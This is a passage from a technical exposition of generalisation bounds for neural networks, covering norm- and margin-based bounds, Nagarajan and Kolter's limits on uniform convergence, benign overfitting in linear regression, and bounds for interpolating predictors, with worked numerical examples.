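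The base model must also be independent of the examples used in the bound. If it was pretrained on those examples with their labels, the prior depends on the data and the guarantee fails, just as it does when the prior is chosen after training. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap for their benchmarks. Overlap is hard to rule out for the mathematics task of Zhu and colleagues, because the problems come from a public collection that appeared in 2024 and the base model dates from February 2026.

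The guarantee for a judge covers one distribution of examples, which depends on the model whose responses the judge checks, that model's system prompt and settings, and the mix of user requests. If any of these changes, the distribution changes too, and the owner needs a new labelled sample to compute a new bound.

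## Measuring the norms and margins of the trained network

Most of the certificates in the last section cover a compressed or noisy version of the network, or need extra training runs. Norm-based bounds apply to the trained network itself. They depend on the size of its weights and on the margin by which it scores the correct class above the others on the training images.

### Why the size of the weights can replace their number

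A linear classifier for two labels, +1 and −1, multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and outputs the score's sign. Its margin on an example is the score times the true label, so the margin is positive when the output is correct. The norm of the weight vector is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Dividing the margin by the norm gives the distance from the input to the boundary between the two labels.

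If no input is longer than B and the class contains only weight vectors with norm at most Λ, we can bound the Rademacher complexity of the scores, which measures how well they can match random signs. We multiply each of the n training inputs by its random sign and add the results. The weight vector that best matches the signs points in the direction of this sum, and its match is Λ/n times the length of the sum. Each of the n terms in the sum has length at most B. Because the signs are independent, the dot products of different terms average to zero, so the length of the sum is on average at most B√n. The complexity is therefore at most ΛB/√n, which does not depend on the number of weights.

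The 0–1 loss cannot use this result, because it ignores the size of the scores. Dividing every weight by 1,000 changes no answer. The ramp loss does depend on the size. For a chosen γ above zero, it is

- 1 if the margin is zero or less,
- 1 − margin/γ if the margin lies between 0 and γ,
- 0 if the margin is γ or more.

The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so a limit on its expected value also limits the test error. Its average over the training set is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ. Its slope is at most 1/γ, so it multiplies the complexity of the scores by at most 1/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector in the class then satisfies

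R ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2ΛB/(γ√n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 60,000 examples, B = 1, Λ = 10 and γ = 1, the middle term is 8.2%, regardless of how many weights the classifier has.

A large margin helps because it allows a coarse description of the weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use a lemma which implies that about (ΛB/γ)²·ln(2d) nats are enough to specify a vector of d weights whose scores on the training inputs are typically within γ of the original ones. In the example, this is 736 nats for 784 weights and about 2,100 nats for 784 million weights.

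The training run now affects both terms, through the margins and norm of the trained network. The owner still has to choose γ. Suppose that in the example 2% of the training examples have a margin below 0.5, 4% below 1 and 10% below 2.

| γ | Share below γ | Norm term | Confidence term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 16.3% | 1.7% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 4% | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 15.8% |

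Multiplying all the weights by ten does not improve the bound. It makes every margin ten times as large, but also the norm.

### Making the bound valid for a norm measured after training

The derivation fixes Λ in advance, but ordinary training does not keep the norm of the weights below any preset limit. Setting Λ to the norm of the trained weights would invalidate the guarantee, just as choosing the prior after training would. A weighted union bound again solves this problem.

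Before training, the owner lists norm levels 10% apart, starting at 1, and gives the k-th level a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)), so that the total is δ. After training, the owner rounds the measured norm up to the next level. A norm of 10 rounds up to 10.8, the 26th level, which raises the norm term from 8.2% to 8.8%. Because the 26th level has only a small share of δ, the confidence term also rises, from 1.7% to 2.8%. A similar list for γ lets the owner choose γ after training.

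Deep networks have one norm per layer, but the list of norm levels can stay short. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, first rescale the layers to have equal norms, which does not change the output of a ReLU network. They then need to cover only a limited range of norms, because no training example can reach the margin γ if the common norm is too small, and the bound exceeds 100% if it is too large. For five layers and 60,000 examples, about 15 levels are enough, which adds ln 15, or 2.7 nats.

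### From one layer to many

The spectral norm of a weight matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. A ReLU unit never increases the difference between two values, so a network can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. In their proof, Neyshabur and colleagues use this product to work out how much noise the weights tolerate.

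1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. In a layer of width h, the noise matrix has a spectral norm of order σ√h, ignoring logarithms.
2. The noise in one layer disturbs that layer's output, and the later layers can magnify the disturbance. If the noise in each of the L layers has a spectral norm of at most 1/L of the layer's own, the output changes by at most e·B times the product of the spectral norms, times the sum over layers of noise norm divided by weight norm.
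3. Choose σ so that no score changes by more than γ/4. Noise then cannot overturn an answer with a margin of γ.
4. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem, with noise of the same size in the prior and the posterior. The KL term is the squared distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior, divided by 2σ².

Let Wₗ be the trained weight matrix of layer l and Zₗ the centre of the prior, usually the starting weights. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to constants and logarithms, the test error exceeds the share of training examples with margin below γ by at most

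(B/γ) · (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖) · L√h · √( Σ ‖Wₗ − Zₗ‖_F² / ‖Wₗ‖² ) / √n

The factor B/γ is the ratio of the inputs' length to the margin, as for the linear classifier. The product of spectral norms limits how much the layers can magnify a disturbance. The factor L√h accounts for noise in all L layers at once, with h weights feeding each unit. The last root measures how far training moved each layer, relative to that layer's spectral norm.

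The bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses the same product but measures distance differently. It takes the length of the change in each unit's incoming weights and sums these lengths over the layer. This sum replaces √h times the Frobenius norm and is never larger, and the two are equal when training has changed every unit by the same amount. Zₗ can be any matrix fixed in advance, such as the identity for a residual network, whose layers add small corrections to their input.

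The product of the spectral norms is a worst case for how much the network can stretch an input. If a square layer's starting weights have variance 2/h, a common choice for ReLU networks, its spectral norm is about 2.8, although the layer and its ReLU units together keep the length of a typical input about the same. For five such layers the product is about 180, and for ten it is about 33,000. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the complexity of a class limited only by this product is at least proportional to it, so no bound that holds for every network in such a class can avoid the product.

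The other factors matter too. Suppose the running example's network, with 784 inputs and one hidden layer, has B times the product of its spectral norms equal to γ. Suppose also that the prior is centred at zero, as Neyshabur and colleagues do, and that each weight matrix has rank one, which makes the distance term as small as possible. This network could hardly distinguish ten digits, but its bound is still 32% without constants and logarithms, and about 11,000% with the constants in the proof.

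The norms of a trained network depend on the training run. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The distributions of raw margins looked similar in the two runs, but the normalised margins, which are the raw margins divided by the bound's complexity term, were clearly smaller for random labels. The bound can therefore distinguish the two runs. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with MNIST being the easier task.

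### More data, larger bounds

A useful bound should also shrink as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested for this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and one image per step. They stopped every run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so that runs on different numbers of images were comparable. They set γ to 10, so at most 1% of the training images had a margin below γ, and then tracked the norm term as the training set grew.

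As the number of training images n increased, the test error fell as n^−0.43, while the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. When n quadrupled, the test error fell to 55% of its previous value and the bounds grew by a factor of at least about 2.6.

The bounds grew with n because these measures of the weights grew. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, so it still grew roughly as n^0.5 after division by √n. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The first layer had the strongest dependence on n. A VC bound, by contrast, shrinks as 1/√n.

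Nagarajan and Kolter tried several fixes. One was to raise γ to the median margin, but half of the training examples then count as errors, so the bound on test error cannot fall below one half. The median margin also grew only as n^0.2, too slowly to offset the growth of the norms. Another was to measure distance from a better centre than the starting weights. But two networks trained from the same starting weights on different samples ended up farther apart as n grew, and so did two trained on the same images in a different order. No single centre could therefore be close to all of them.

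| Setting | Test error | Norm term of the bounds | Effect of four times the data on the norm term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1, γ = 10 | n^−0.43 | n^0.68 | × 2.6 |
| Same networks, γ = median margin | n^−0.43 | n^0.48 | × 1.9 |
| Batch size 32 | n^−0.44 | n^−0.23 | × 0.73 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.35 | n^−0.066 | × 0.91 |

Larger batches reduce the problem but do not remove it. With 32 images per step, the bounds fell as the training set grew, but their decay exponent was only about half that of the test error. With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, smaller batches raised the bounds by a factor of about 100 while slightly lowering the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that small batches make the updates noisier, and that the noise moves the weights farther without harming the predictions. Test error stayed the same along the straight line between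 the weights of two networks trained from the same initialisation on different samples.

The bounds also grew at widths of 128 (as n^0.94) and 2,000 (as n^0.79). The distance and the product of norms still grew with the squared error, at rates of about n^0.3 or more, so the growth did not come only from the cross-entropy loss, which rewards ever larger scores. Nagarajan and Kolter blame the method of proof as well as these particular norms, and support this with a theorem discussed in the next section.

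### Norm bounds since 2019

No norm-based bound is yet numerically useful for a deep network trained in the ordinary way. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, using weight decay and batches of 128 images, and varied the width of seven of those layers from 64 to 4,096. The gap between test and training error was 1.6% to 2.2%. The complexity measure of Bartlett and colleagues, divided by the margin, was between 2 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^16, roughly a million times the VC dimension. Even if we treat the smallest of these figures like a VC dimension, divide it by the 60,000 training images and take the square root, the result is about 190,000, where 1 would mean a gap of 100%.

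Li and Xu propose a replacement that counts, layer by layer, how many directions the network's internal features occupy. In the widest network, the last seven hidden layers had 4,096 units each, but the features occupied only 12 to 59 directions. The product of spectral norms enters their measure only through a logarithm. As the width grew from 64 to 4,096, the measure fell from 6.4 × 10^7 to 4.8 × 10^7, while the VC dimension rose 23-fold. This is the right trend, but 4.8 × 10^7 still gives a bound of about 2,800% for 60,000 images, before constants. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the bound is about 720%, and the true gap was 5.8%. The version that uses only the training sample also relies on a condition on the features, and it is not known whether trained networks satisfy it.

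Other work tries to reduce the effect of the product of norms. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, call the earlier spectral bounds "largely vacuous by large margins". Their own bound uses the fact that trained weight matrices tend to have low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. It raises the product to a power between 0 and 1, which can be chosen separately for each layer after training. At a power of 0 the norms drop out, and the bound counts the parameters that low-rank matrices need. For L layers of width h and rank r, the number of examples must then exceed the order of h·r·L², instead of h²·L². For five layers of width 1,024 and 60,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound falls from about 2,100% at full rank to about 210% at rank 10 and 65% at rank 1. A further version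 replaces part of the product with the largest activations measured on the training images, which are usually much smaller than the norms allow.

Most norm-based results in the related work surveyed in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) also still depend on a product of weight norms. Some bounds contain universal constants that nobody can calculate, as Bazinet and colleagues point out, so the owner cannot turn these bounds into a percentage.

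The known exceptions restrict the network or its training. Ledent and colleagues describe PAC-Bayes bounds for two-layer networks that depend mainly on Frobenius norms, have no extra width factor, and are non-vacuous in several cases. These bounds apply to a predictor with random weights and only two kinds of smooth activation function, and versions for a single fixed network bring the width factor back. Nagarajan and Kolter list other small bounds for shallow networks, but these need specially chosen learning rates or batch sizes, and one of them shrinks only as n^−0.16.

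Restricting the training can also keep the distance term small. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start from a network whose weights implement a known algorithm for recognising textures, and allow fine-tuning to move the weights only within a fixed radius. If the network's scores are stable under small changes to the weights, their bound on the gap is proportional to the radius and shrinks as 1/√n. Because the radius is fixed in advance, it does not increase with more data, whereas the distance did in Nagarajan and Kolter's runs. However, the starting network must already be close to a good one.

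## Restricting the bound to predictors that training can return

A uniform bound covers every setting of the network's weights, including settings that fit random labels. Gradient descent on real digits never reaches most of these settings, so a natural fix is to take the supremum only over the predictors that training returns. Nagarajan and Kolter made this restriction as tight as possible and constructed learning problems in which the trained predictor is almost always right on new data, yet the restricted bound is still close to 100%.

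### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

If we fix the source, the architecture, the optimiser and the random choices of the run, such as the starting weights, each training set S leads to exactly one predictor, h_S. A bound at 95% confidence may fail for 5% of training sets, so we can pick any collection of training sets with a total probability of at least 95% and ignore the rest. For the guarantee to hold, the class must contain every predictor that training returns on a set in the collection, but it needs no others.

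Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform bound as the smallest B for which some collection of this kind satisfies

|R(h) − R̂_S(h)| ≤ B

for every training set S in the collection and every predictor h in the class. R̂_S(h) is the error of h on S, whether or not S is the set that produced h. Computing this B would take complete knowledge of the source, which no owner has. It serves as a lower limit: whatever properties of the trained weights a proof exploits, a uniform bound on the absolute gap cannot be smaller.

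### A classifier that memorises noise without harm

Their simplest example is a linear classifier for two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z is normally distributed with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to raise the score of the correct class. After training, the signal weights are 2n·u, and the noise weights are the sum of yᵢzᵢ over the training examples.

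The signal contributes 2n·u·2u = 4 to the score of the correct class on every input. The noise weights contain each training example's noise vector, which adds its squared length, 32, to that example's score. They also contain the noise vectors of all the other examples, but random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the overlaps between those vectors and the example's own add up to a random term with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), which is 1.0 with D = 1,000n.

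| Input | Signal | Own noise | Score for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | 36 ± 1 |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | −28 ± 1 |

The training error is zero. The predictor mislabels a fresh example only if the random term falls more than four standard deviations below its mean, so the test error is about 0.004%. It mislabels every training example if the noise in those examples is negated.

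The normal distribution gives z and −z the same density, so the negated set S′ is exactly as likely a sample as S. For any collection of training sets with a probability of 95%, a random S falls outside the collection with probability at most 5%, and so does S′. The test error of h_S is unusually high with probability at most 5%, and h_S gets some example in S′ right with probability at most 3.3%. These four probabilities add up to at most 18.3%, so some S avoids all four events. For that S, the class contains h_S and the collection contains S′. The test error of h_S is near 0% and its error on S′ is 100%, so B is at least 99.99%.

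As with the lookup table, each predictor has its own bad training set, so no choice of collection helps. The theorem holds for any failure probability δ up to ¼ once D is at least a constant times n·ln(n/δ), and increasing D can make the test error arbitrarily small.

A norm-based bound also fails here. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length 5.7, and nearly all training margins exceed 32, so the norm term for linear classifiers is about 210% for every n. Giving each predictor its own bound doesn't help, because a bound on the absolute gap of h_S must also cover the case where the sample is S′. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to the two main ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound for a noisy network into one for a fixed network.

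### Two spheres

The linear example depends on coordinates that contain only noise. To check that ordinary training can produce the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter drew inputs uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, of radii 1 and 1.1, each with its own label. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, using the same stopping rule as in their MNIST runs. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.5.

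To build the bad set, they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. This set is again as likely a sample as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. Plots of the decision boundary show that it bends so far near each training point that the region with that point's label extends past the other sphere. Each moved point is only 0.1 from its original, while two random points on the unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so fresh inputs hardly ever fall into these bends.

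When the outer sphere has radius 2, the network classifies both the test data and the moved points perfectly, so the argument gives no lower limit on B. The effect also weakens when the training set is large for the size of the network. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent generally finds boundaries that are simple overall but have many tiny irregularities around the training data. The experiment supports this for one artificial task, not for networks trained on images.

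### Errors on the harmless side

In both examples, the large gap belongs to a predictor that does well on new data and badly on some sample. Someone relying on a predictor needs protection only from the opposite case, where the training error is lower than the error on new data. Bartlett and Long (2020) raise this objection to the theorem in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but reply that the existing techniques all bound both sides and are not easy to make one-sided.

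Their method cannot rule out one-sided bounds either, as Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) point out in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. If training usually returns a predictor with a test error of at most 0.01%, we can choose the collection to contain only the training sets for which it does. Every predictor returned from those sets then has a test error of at most 0.01%, so none can have a test error more than 0.01 percentage points above its training error. This one-sided uniform bound is tight but circular, because choosing the collection requires already knowing the test errors. A useful bound has to start from something measurable, such as the norm of the weights.

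Another approach is to take the supremum only over predictors with zero training error on the sample at hand. The predictor h_S has an error of 100% on S′, so it is excluded there. This kind of bound is as old as the theory, and it gives the fast rate for a finite class that contains a perfect predictor. A tight version is hard to prove for classes as rich as those above, especially when the labels contain errors.

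### Exact fits to noisy labels

Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong in both the training set and new data, and that the network still fits all the training labels. Its training error is 0%, but no predictor can have a test error below 10%. Any valid bound on the test error must therefore be at least 10%, and a bound that is too large by a factor of ten is 100%.

The description-length bound cannot come close to 10% in this case. If each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine, the 60,000 labels contain about 0.54 nats of randomness per example, even given the correct labels. By the same argument as for fully random labels, any predictor that fits them all needs a description of about 32,700 nats, and the bound is at least 42%. A network that does not fit the wrong labels, and so has a training error of 10%, has a bound of 28% if its description takes 6,000 nats.

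Mathematicians have studied this problem mostly in linear regression, where they can calculate the trained predictor exactly. The label is now a number, y = w⋆·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. The test error of a weight vector w is σ² plus the average squared difference between w·x and w⋆·x, so it is at least σ². If the labels have mean 0 and variance 1, and half of the variance is noise, the best possible test error is 0.5, and always predicting zero gives a test error of 1. A bound that is twice the true test error is then at least 1, so it can't establish that a trained predictor is better than always predicting zero.

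Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro use an example with a few signal features of variance 1 and a huge number of junk features, which do not affect the label and have a total variance λ, spread evenly. One case has 10 signal features, λ = 600, n = 60,000 and σ² = 0.5. Gradient descent from zero weights returns the shortest weight vector that fits every training label, known as the minimum-norm interpolator.

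This vector stores the noise in the junk weights. The junk part of each input has a squared length of 600 and is almost orthogonal to the junk parts of all the others. Adding e/600 times an input's junk part to the weights absorbs an error e in its label, because it shifts the prediction on that input by e and leaves other predictions almost unchanged. Each such change adds e²/600 to the squared length of the weights, for a total of 50 across all 60,000 labels. As the number of junk features goes to infinity, the predictions on new inputs become those of ridge regression, which penalises large weights, on the signal features alone. In this limit, the test error is 0.5001.

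Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and define two effective ranks of the directions after the k-th:

r_k = (Σ vᵢ) / v_{k+1} and N_k = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ², with all sums over i > k

If all these directions have the same variance, both ranks equal their number. Let k⋆ be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. When k⋆ is well below n, the expected excess risk that comes from fitting the noise lies between constant multiples of

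σ²·(k⋆/n + n/N_{k⋆})

So the number of examples must be much larger than the number of important directions and much smaller than the number of unimportant ones, which store the noise. With 10 signal features and 6 million junk features, the two terms are 0.02% and 1%. With 120,000 directions of equal variance, n/N is 50% and the overfitting does harm. A further term, due to the true weights, is small if r₀ is small compared with n. In the first example, r₀ is 610.

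These conditions are restrictive when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution. If the k-th variance is k^−a·ln(k+1)^−b, overfitting is benign only for a = 1 and b > 1. A wide range of variance patterns allows benign overfitting when the dimension grows faster than the number of examples. The results also assume that the average label for a given input is a linear function of that input. When it is not, the minimum-norm interpolator generally does not approach the best linear predictor, according to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022).

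### Uniform bounds for predictors with zero training error

Two-sided uniform bounds also fail in the junk-feature example. If training on S with all junk features negated gives w, then in the pure-noise case w predicts −y on every example in S with label y, so its mean squared error on S is 4σ², while its test error is close to σ². Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro prove that the two-sided gap is therefore at least 3σ² in the limit for any collection of typical training sets and many interpolating methods, including the one that minimises the sum of absolute weights. If the class consists of all weight vectors no longer than the trained one, the two-sided gap grows without limit.

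But for weight vectors that fit exactly, they obtained the limit of the worst case. Among all exact fits at most α times as long as the shortest one, the largest test error approaches

α²·σ²

as first the number of junk features and then n goes to infinity, with λ/n going to zero. The shortest exact fit has α = 1, so its bound is the lowest possible test error. A fit that is 10% longer has a test error of at most 1.21σ². Neither a short weight vector nor an exact fit is enough on its own, but together they guarantee a good predictor.

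The α² comes from the squared length of the weight vector. We can change the test error and keep the exact fit only by adding a vector that gives zero on every training input. Moving a signal weight by 1 changes the predictions on the 60,000 training inputs, and cancelling these changes with junk weights takes a squared length of n/λ = 100. Each unit of squared length therefore adds about 0.01 to the test error. The shortest exact fit has a squared length of about σ²n/λ, so an exact fit α times as long has an extra squared length of (α² − 1)σ²n/λ, which adds at most (α² − 1)σ² to the test error.

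Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a bound of this kind for any pattern of variances and any compact set K of weight vectors. They assume normally distributed inputs, at least as many features as examples, and labels that are linear in the input plus normal noise. Choose k principal directions to treat separately, usually the few with the largest variance, and let x′ be the part of a fresh input that lies in the remaining directions. The bound uses

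- W, the average over inputs of the largest value of |w·x′| for w in K,
- s, the largest standard deviation of w·x′ for w in K,
- s⋆, the standard deviation of w⋆·x′.

W is the Gaussian width of K and plays the role of Rademacher complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in K with zero training error satisfies

R(w) ≤ (1 + β)/n · [ W + (s + s⋆)·√(2 ln(32/δ)) ]²

where β = C·(√(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(k/n)) and C is at most 66. The theorem requires δ ≤ ¼ and β ≤ 1. If K contains all weight vectors of length at most Λ, the main term is at most Λ² times the average squared length of x′, divided by n.

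### Small but non-zero training error

Training rarely reaches exactly zero. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extended the result to every training error under the same assumptions on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in K satisfies

R(w) ≤ (1 + β) · ( √R̂(w) + W/√n + (s + s⋆)·√(2 ln(32/δ)/n) )²

Here C is 32. The bound also holds for all enlarged or shrunken copies of K at once, so the owner can use the length of the weight vector measured after training. Without the small terms, the bound is the square of the sum of √R̂ and the Rademacher complexity. The optimistic rates of Srebro and colleagues have the same form, but they multiply the squared complexity by an extra factor of up to 200,000·ln³ n, which is about 270 million for 60,000 examples.

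The proof uses Gordon's comparison inequality to replace the random matrix of training inputs with two random vectors. After the replacement, √R̂(w) is at least about √R(w) minus the amount by which w can match the random draw by chance, which is at most W/√n. Rearranging gives the bound.

The junk-feature example shows how tight the bound is. If training fits only a fraction a of the noise in each label, the training error is (1 − a)²σ² and the junk weights give W/√n = aσ.

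| Share of the noise absorbed | Training error | W/√n | (√R̂ + W/√n)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0.125 | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

The main term and the test error are both 0.5 in every row. Absorbing noise lowers the training error, but the growth of the weights offsets this exactly, so the norms can grow with the training set here without ruining the bound.

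For the full bound at 95% confidence, k is 10, β is 0.64, and the trained weights have a squared length of 50.5. The bound is then 1.64 × 0.505 = 0.83, compared with a test error of 0.50 and an error of 1 for always answering zero. With a hundred times as many examples and the same λ/n, β falls to 0.06 and the bound to about 0.54. So a uniform bound can certify a predictor that has memorised all its noisy labels, if we are sure that the inputs are normally distributed and know their variances.

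### Bounding a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided bound but apply it to a different predictor. They pair the trained predictor h with a surrogate q and split the gap:

R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(q)] + [R(q) − R̂(q)] + [R̂(q) − R̂(h)]

The surrogate should behave like h on new data but depend less on the training set. This makes it fit the training data worse but allows a two-sided uniform bound to control its generalisation gap, the middle bracket.

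For linear regression, they take q to be the shortest weight vector that fits the training labels with the noise removed. The last bracket is the average squared noise, which is close to σ². The middle bracket goes to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting, uniformly over all the surrogates that training sets could produce. The first bracket is the extra test error from fitting the noise, which the theorem on benign overfitting bounds. The expected test error therefore approaches σ².

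Another of their examples works without noise. The inputs are strings of 100 bits, and the correct label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings that are the exact opposite of some training input. With 60,000 examples, its test error is below 10^−25. Yet flipping every bit and label in the training set gives an equally likely sample, and the same classifier is almost certainly wrong on every example in it. To build the surrogate, they redraw the first k bits of every training input, with matching labels, each time they need a prediction. This does not change the expected test error. Their bound on the expected gap is 85% for k = 20 and 0.08% for k = 30, so discarding less than a third of the bits is enough.

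Discarding too much makes the argument circular. If the surrogate keeps nothing from the training set, its gap is zero on average, and the last bracket contains the whole gap of the original predictor. If the surrogate keeps everything, it is the original predictor. The method is useful only between these extremes, and two of the three brackets must be bounded by other techniques.

Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered a surrogate for their linear classifier, made by setting its noise weights to zero. The surrogate has few parameters and a small bound, but they object that this does not fully explain why the original classifier works. The regression surrogate also has a practical limitation. It requires noise-free labels, so a network's owner cannot compute it. Compressed surrogates can be computed, and their disagreement with the original network can be measured on unlabelled data.

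### When the bound depends only on the trained predictor

Bartlett and Long prove a negative result about bounds on the excess risk that depend only on the returned predictor, the number of examples n and the confidence level. Such a bound may use the norm or any other property of the weights. It must be valid for all sources whose inputs and labels have suitably light tails, and it must not grow by more than a fixed factor when n increases by up to a factor of two. For any such bound, they construct sources with normally distributed inputs for which the minimum-norm interpolator has excess risk of at most a constant divided by √n. For most values of n, however, the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least ½.

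The proof compares two data sources. Suppose the first has only 60,000 distinct inputs, all equally likely, with noisy labels, and the training set is 60,000 examples drawn from it. About 37% of the inputs appear exactly once in the training set. On each of these, the predictor returns the one noisy label it was trained on, so its expected squared error against a fresh label is 2σ² instead of σ². The excess risk is therefore at least 0.37σ².

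In samples from the first source, some inputs appear several times with different labels. Merging the repeats into one example with the average label does not change the minimum-norm solution. The merged sample has about 38,000 examples and the same distribution as a sample from a second source, in which inputs never repeat. The returned predictor and the number of distinct examples therefore have the same distribution for both sources. A bound that depends only on these must be large for the first source, so it is also large for the second, even though overfitting is benign there.

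Koehler and colleagues answer that bounds of this kind cannot use the training error, which their own result relies on. In the example, the training error distinguishes the two sources. It is about 0.37σ² for the first source, where repeated inputs with conflicting labels make an exact fit impossible, and zero for the second. Koehler and colleagues' bound also concerns the gap rather than the excess risk, and it applies only to normally distributed inputs, which excludes the first source, so both theorems hold. Showing that a network is close to the best possible requires more than its weights and the number of examples.

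### The worst exact fit and a typical one

Even a uniform bound restricted to exact fits has to cover the worst of them. In the junk-feature example, exact fits up to twice as long as the shortest one can have a test error of 4σ² = 2, twice that of always answering zero. Most of them have a much lower test error. With 6 million junk features, suppose we double the length of the shortest fit by adding a random vector that gives zero on all training inputs. The squared length grows by about 150, but nearly all of the added length goes into the weights on junk features, which each have a variance of 0.0001, so the test error rises by only about 0.015.

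Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, study such typical fits in nonlinear models. A fixed teacher function generates the labels without noise, and some setting of the student model's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. Let d be the number of weights and d′ the dimension of the set of all settings that reproduce the teacher. They prove that, once there are

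d − d′ + 1

training examples, a random draw from all settings that fit the training data has a test error of exactly zero, with probability 1. For example, suppose the student computes a·b·x and the teacher computes 2x. The correct settings form the curve ab = 2, so d = 2, d′ = 1, and two examples suffice.

The theorem requires the outputs of both functions to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Two different analytic functions agree only on a set of inputs with probability zero. Each new example therefore eliminates almost all the wrong settings that still fit, which lowers their dimension by at least one. After d − d′ + 1 examples, their dimension is below d′. Wrong settings may still exist, so the worst exact fit may still be bad, but a random draw almost never gives one.

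For a network with 100,000 weights and 60,000 examples, the theorem applies if the set of correct weight settings has at least 40,001 dimensions. Larger networks have more redundant weights, so they don't necessarily need more examples. However, the theorem's strong assumptions exclude label noise and ReLU units, and require each label to be an exact number, which gives one equation per example. A class label such as "7" doesn't qualify because it gives only inequalities between scores.

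For classification, the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the error of a predictor drawn at random from those that fit the training set exactly. Let the prior be uniform over all weight settings and the posterior uniform over those that fit. The KL term is then ln(1/p), where p is the share of settings that fit. If p is e^−6,000, the bound is 9.5%, the same as for a description of 6,000 nats, whatever the number of weights. Such a small share is hard to estimate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, p is at most about e^−32,700, so the bound is at least about 42%, as above.

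In practice, nobody trains a network by drawing at random from the predictors that fit the training data exactly. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments by Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) and Mingard and colleagues (2021) in which stochastic gradient descent returned similar predictors to such random sampling. In experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2023), generalisation depended little on the optimiser. If training also resembled random sampling in large networks, a bound for the typical exact fit would cover the trained network too, but these guarantees apply only to the random draw.

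### What is missing for deep networks

The tight results for regression depend on facts that have no known counterpart for deep networks. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero returns the exact fit with the shortest weight vector, and the length of that vector is the right measure of complexity. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues call the right measure for neural networks an open question. Even with that measure, a bound for networks that fit noisy labels would have to be accurate to well within a factor of two, and the best norm-based measures in the last section gave bounds far above 100%. The proofs also assume normally distributed inputs. Koehler and colleagues suspect that similar bounds hold much more widely, but leave this open.

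Writing in August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a common way of filling this gap. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class to a small difference between training and test error. Newer explanations rely instead on the claim that gradient descent favours simple predictors, meaning those with a low norm or a short description. In their view, no theorem connects such a property of a single predictor to good generalisation, so the word "simplicity" hides an assumption about the task. The description-length bounds do connect a property of a single predictor to test error, but only when the prior suits the task. The regression theorems do so only when the inputs follow the assumed distribution.

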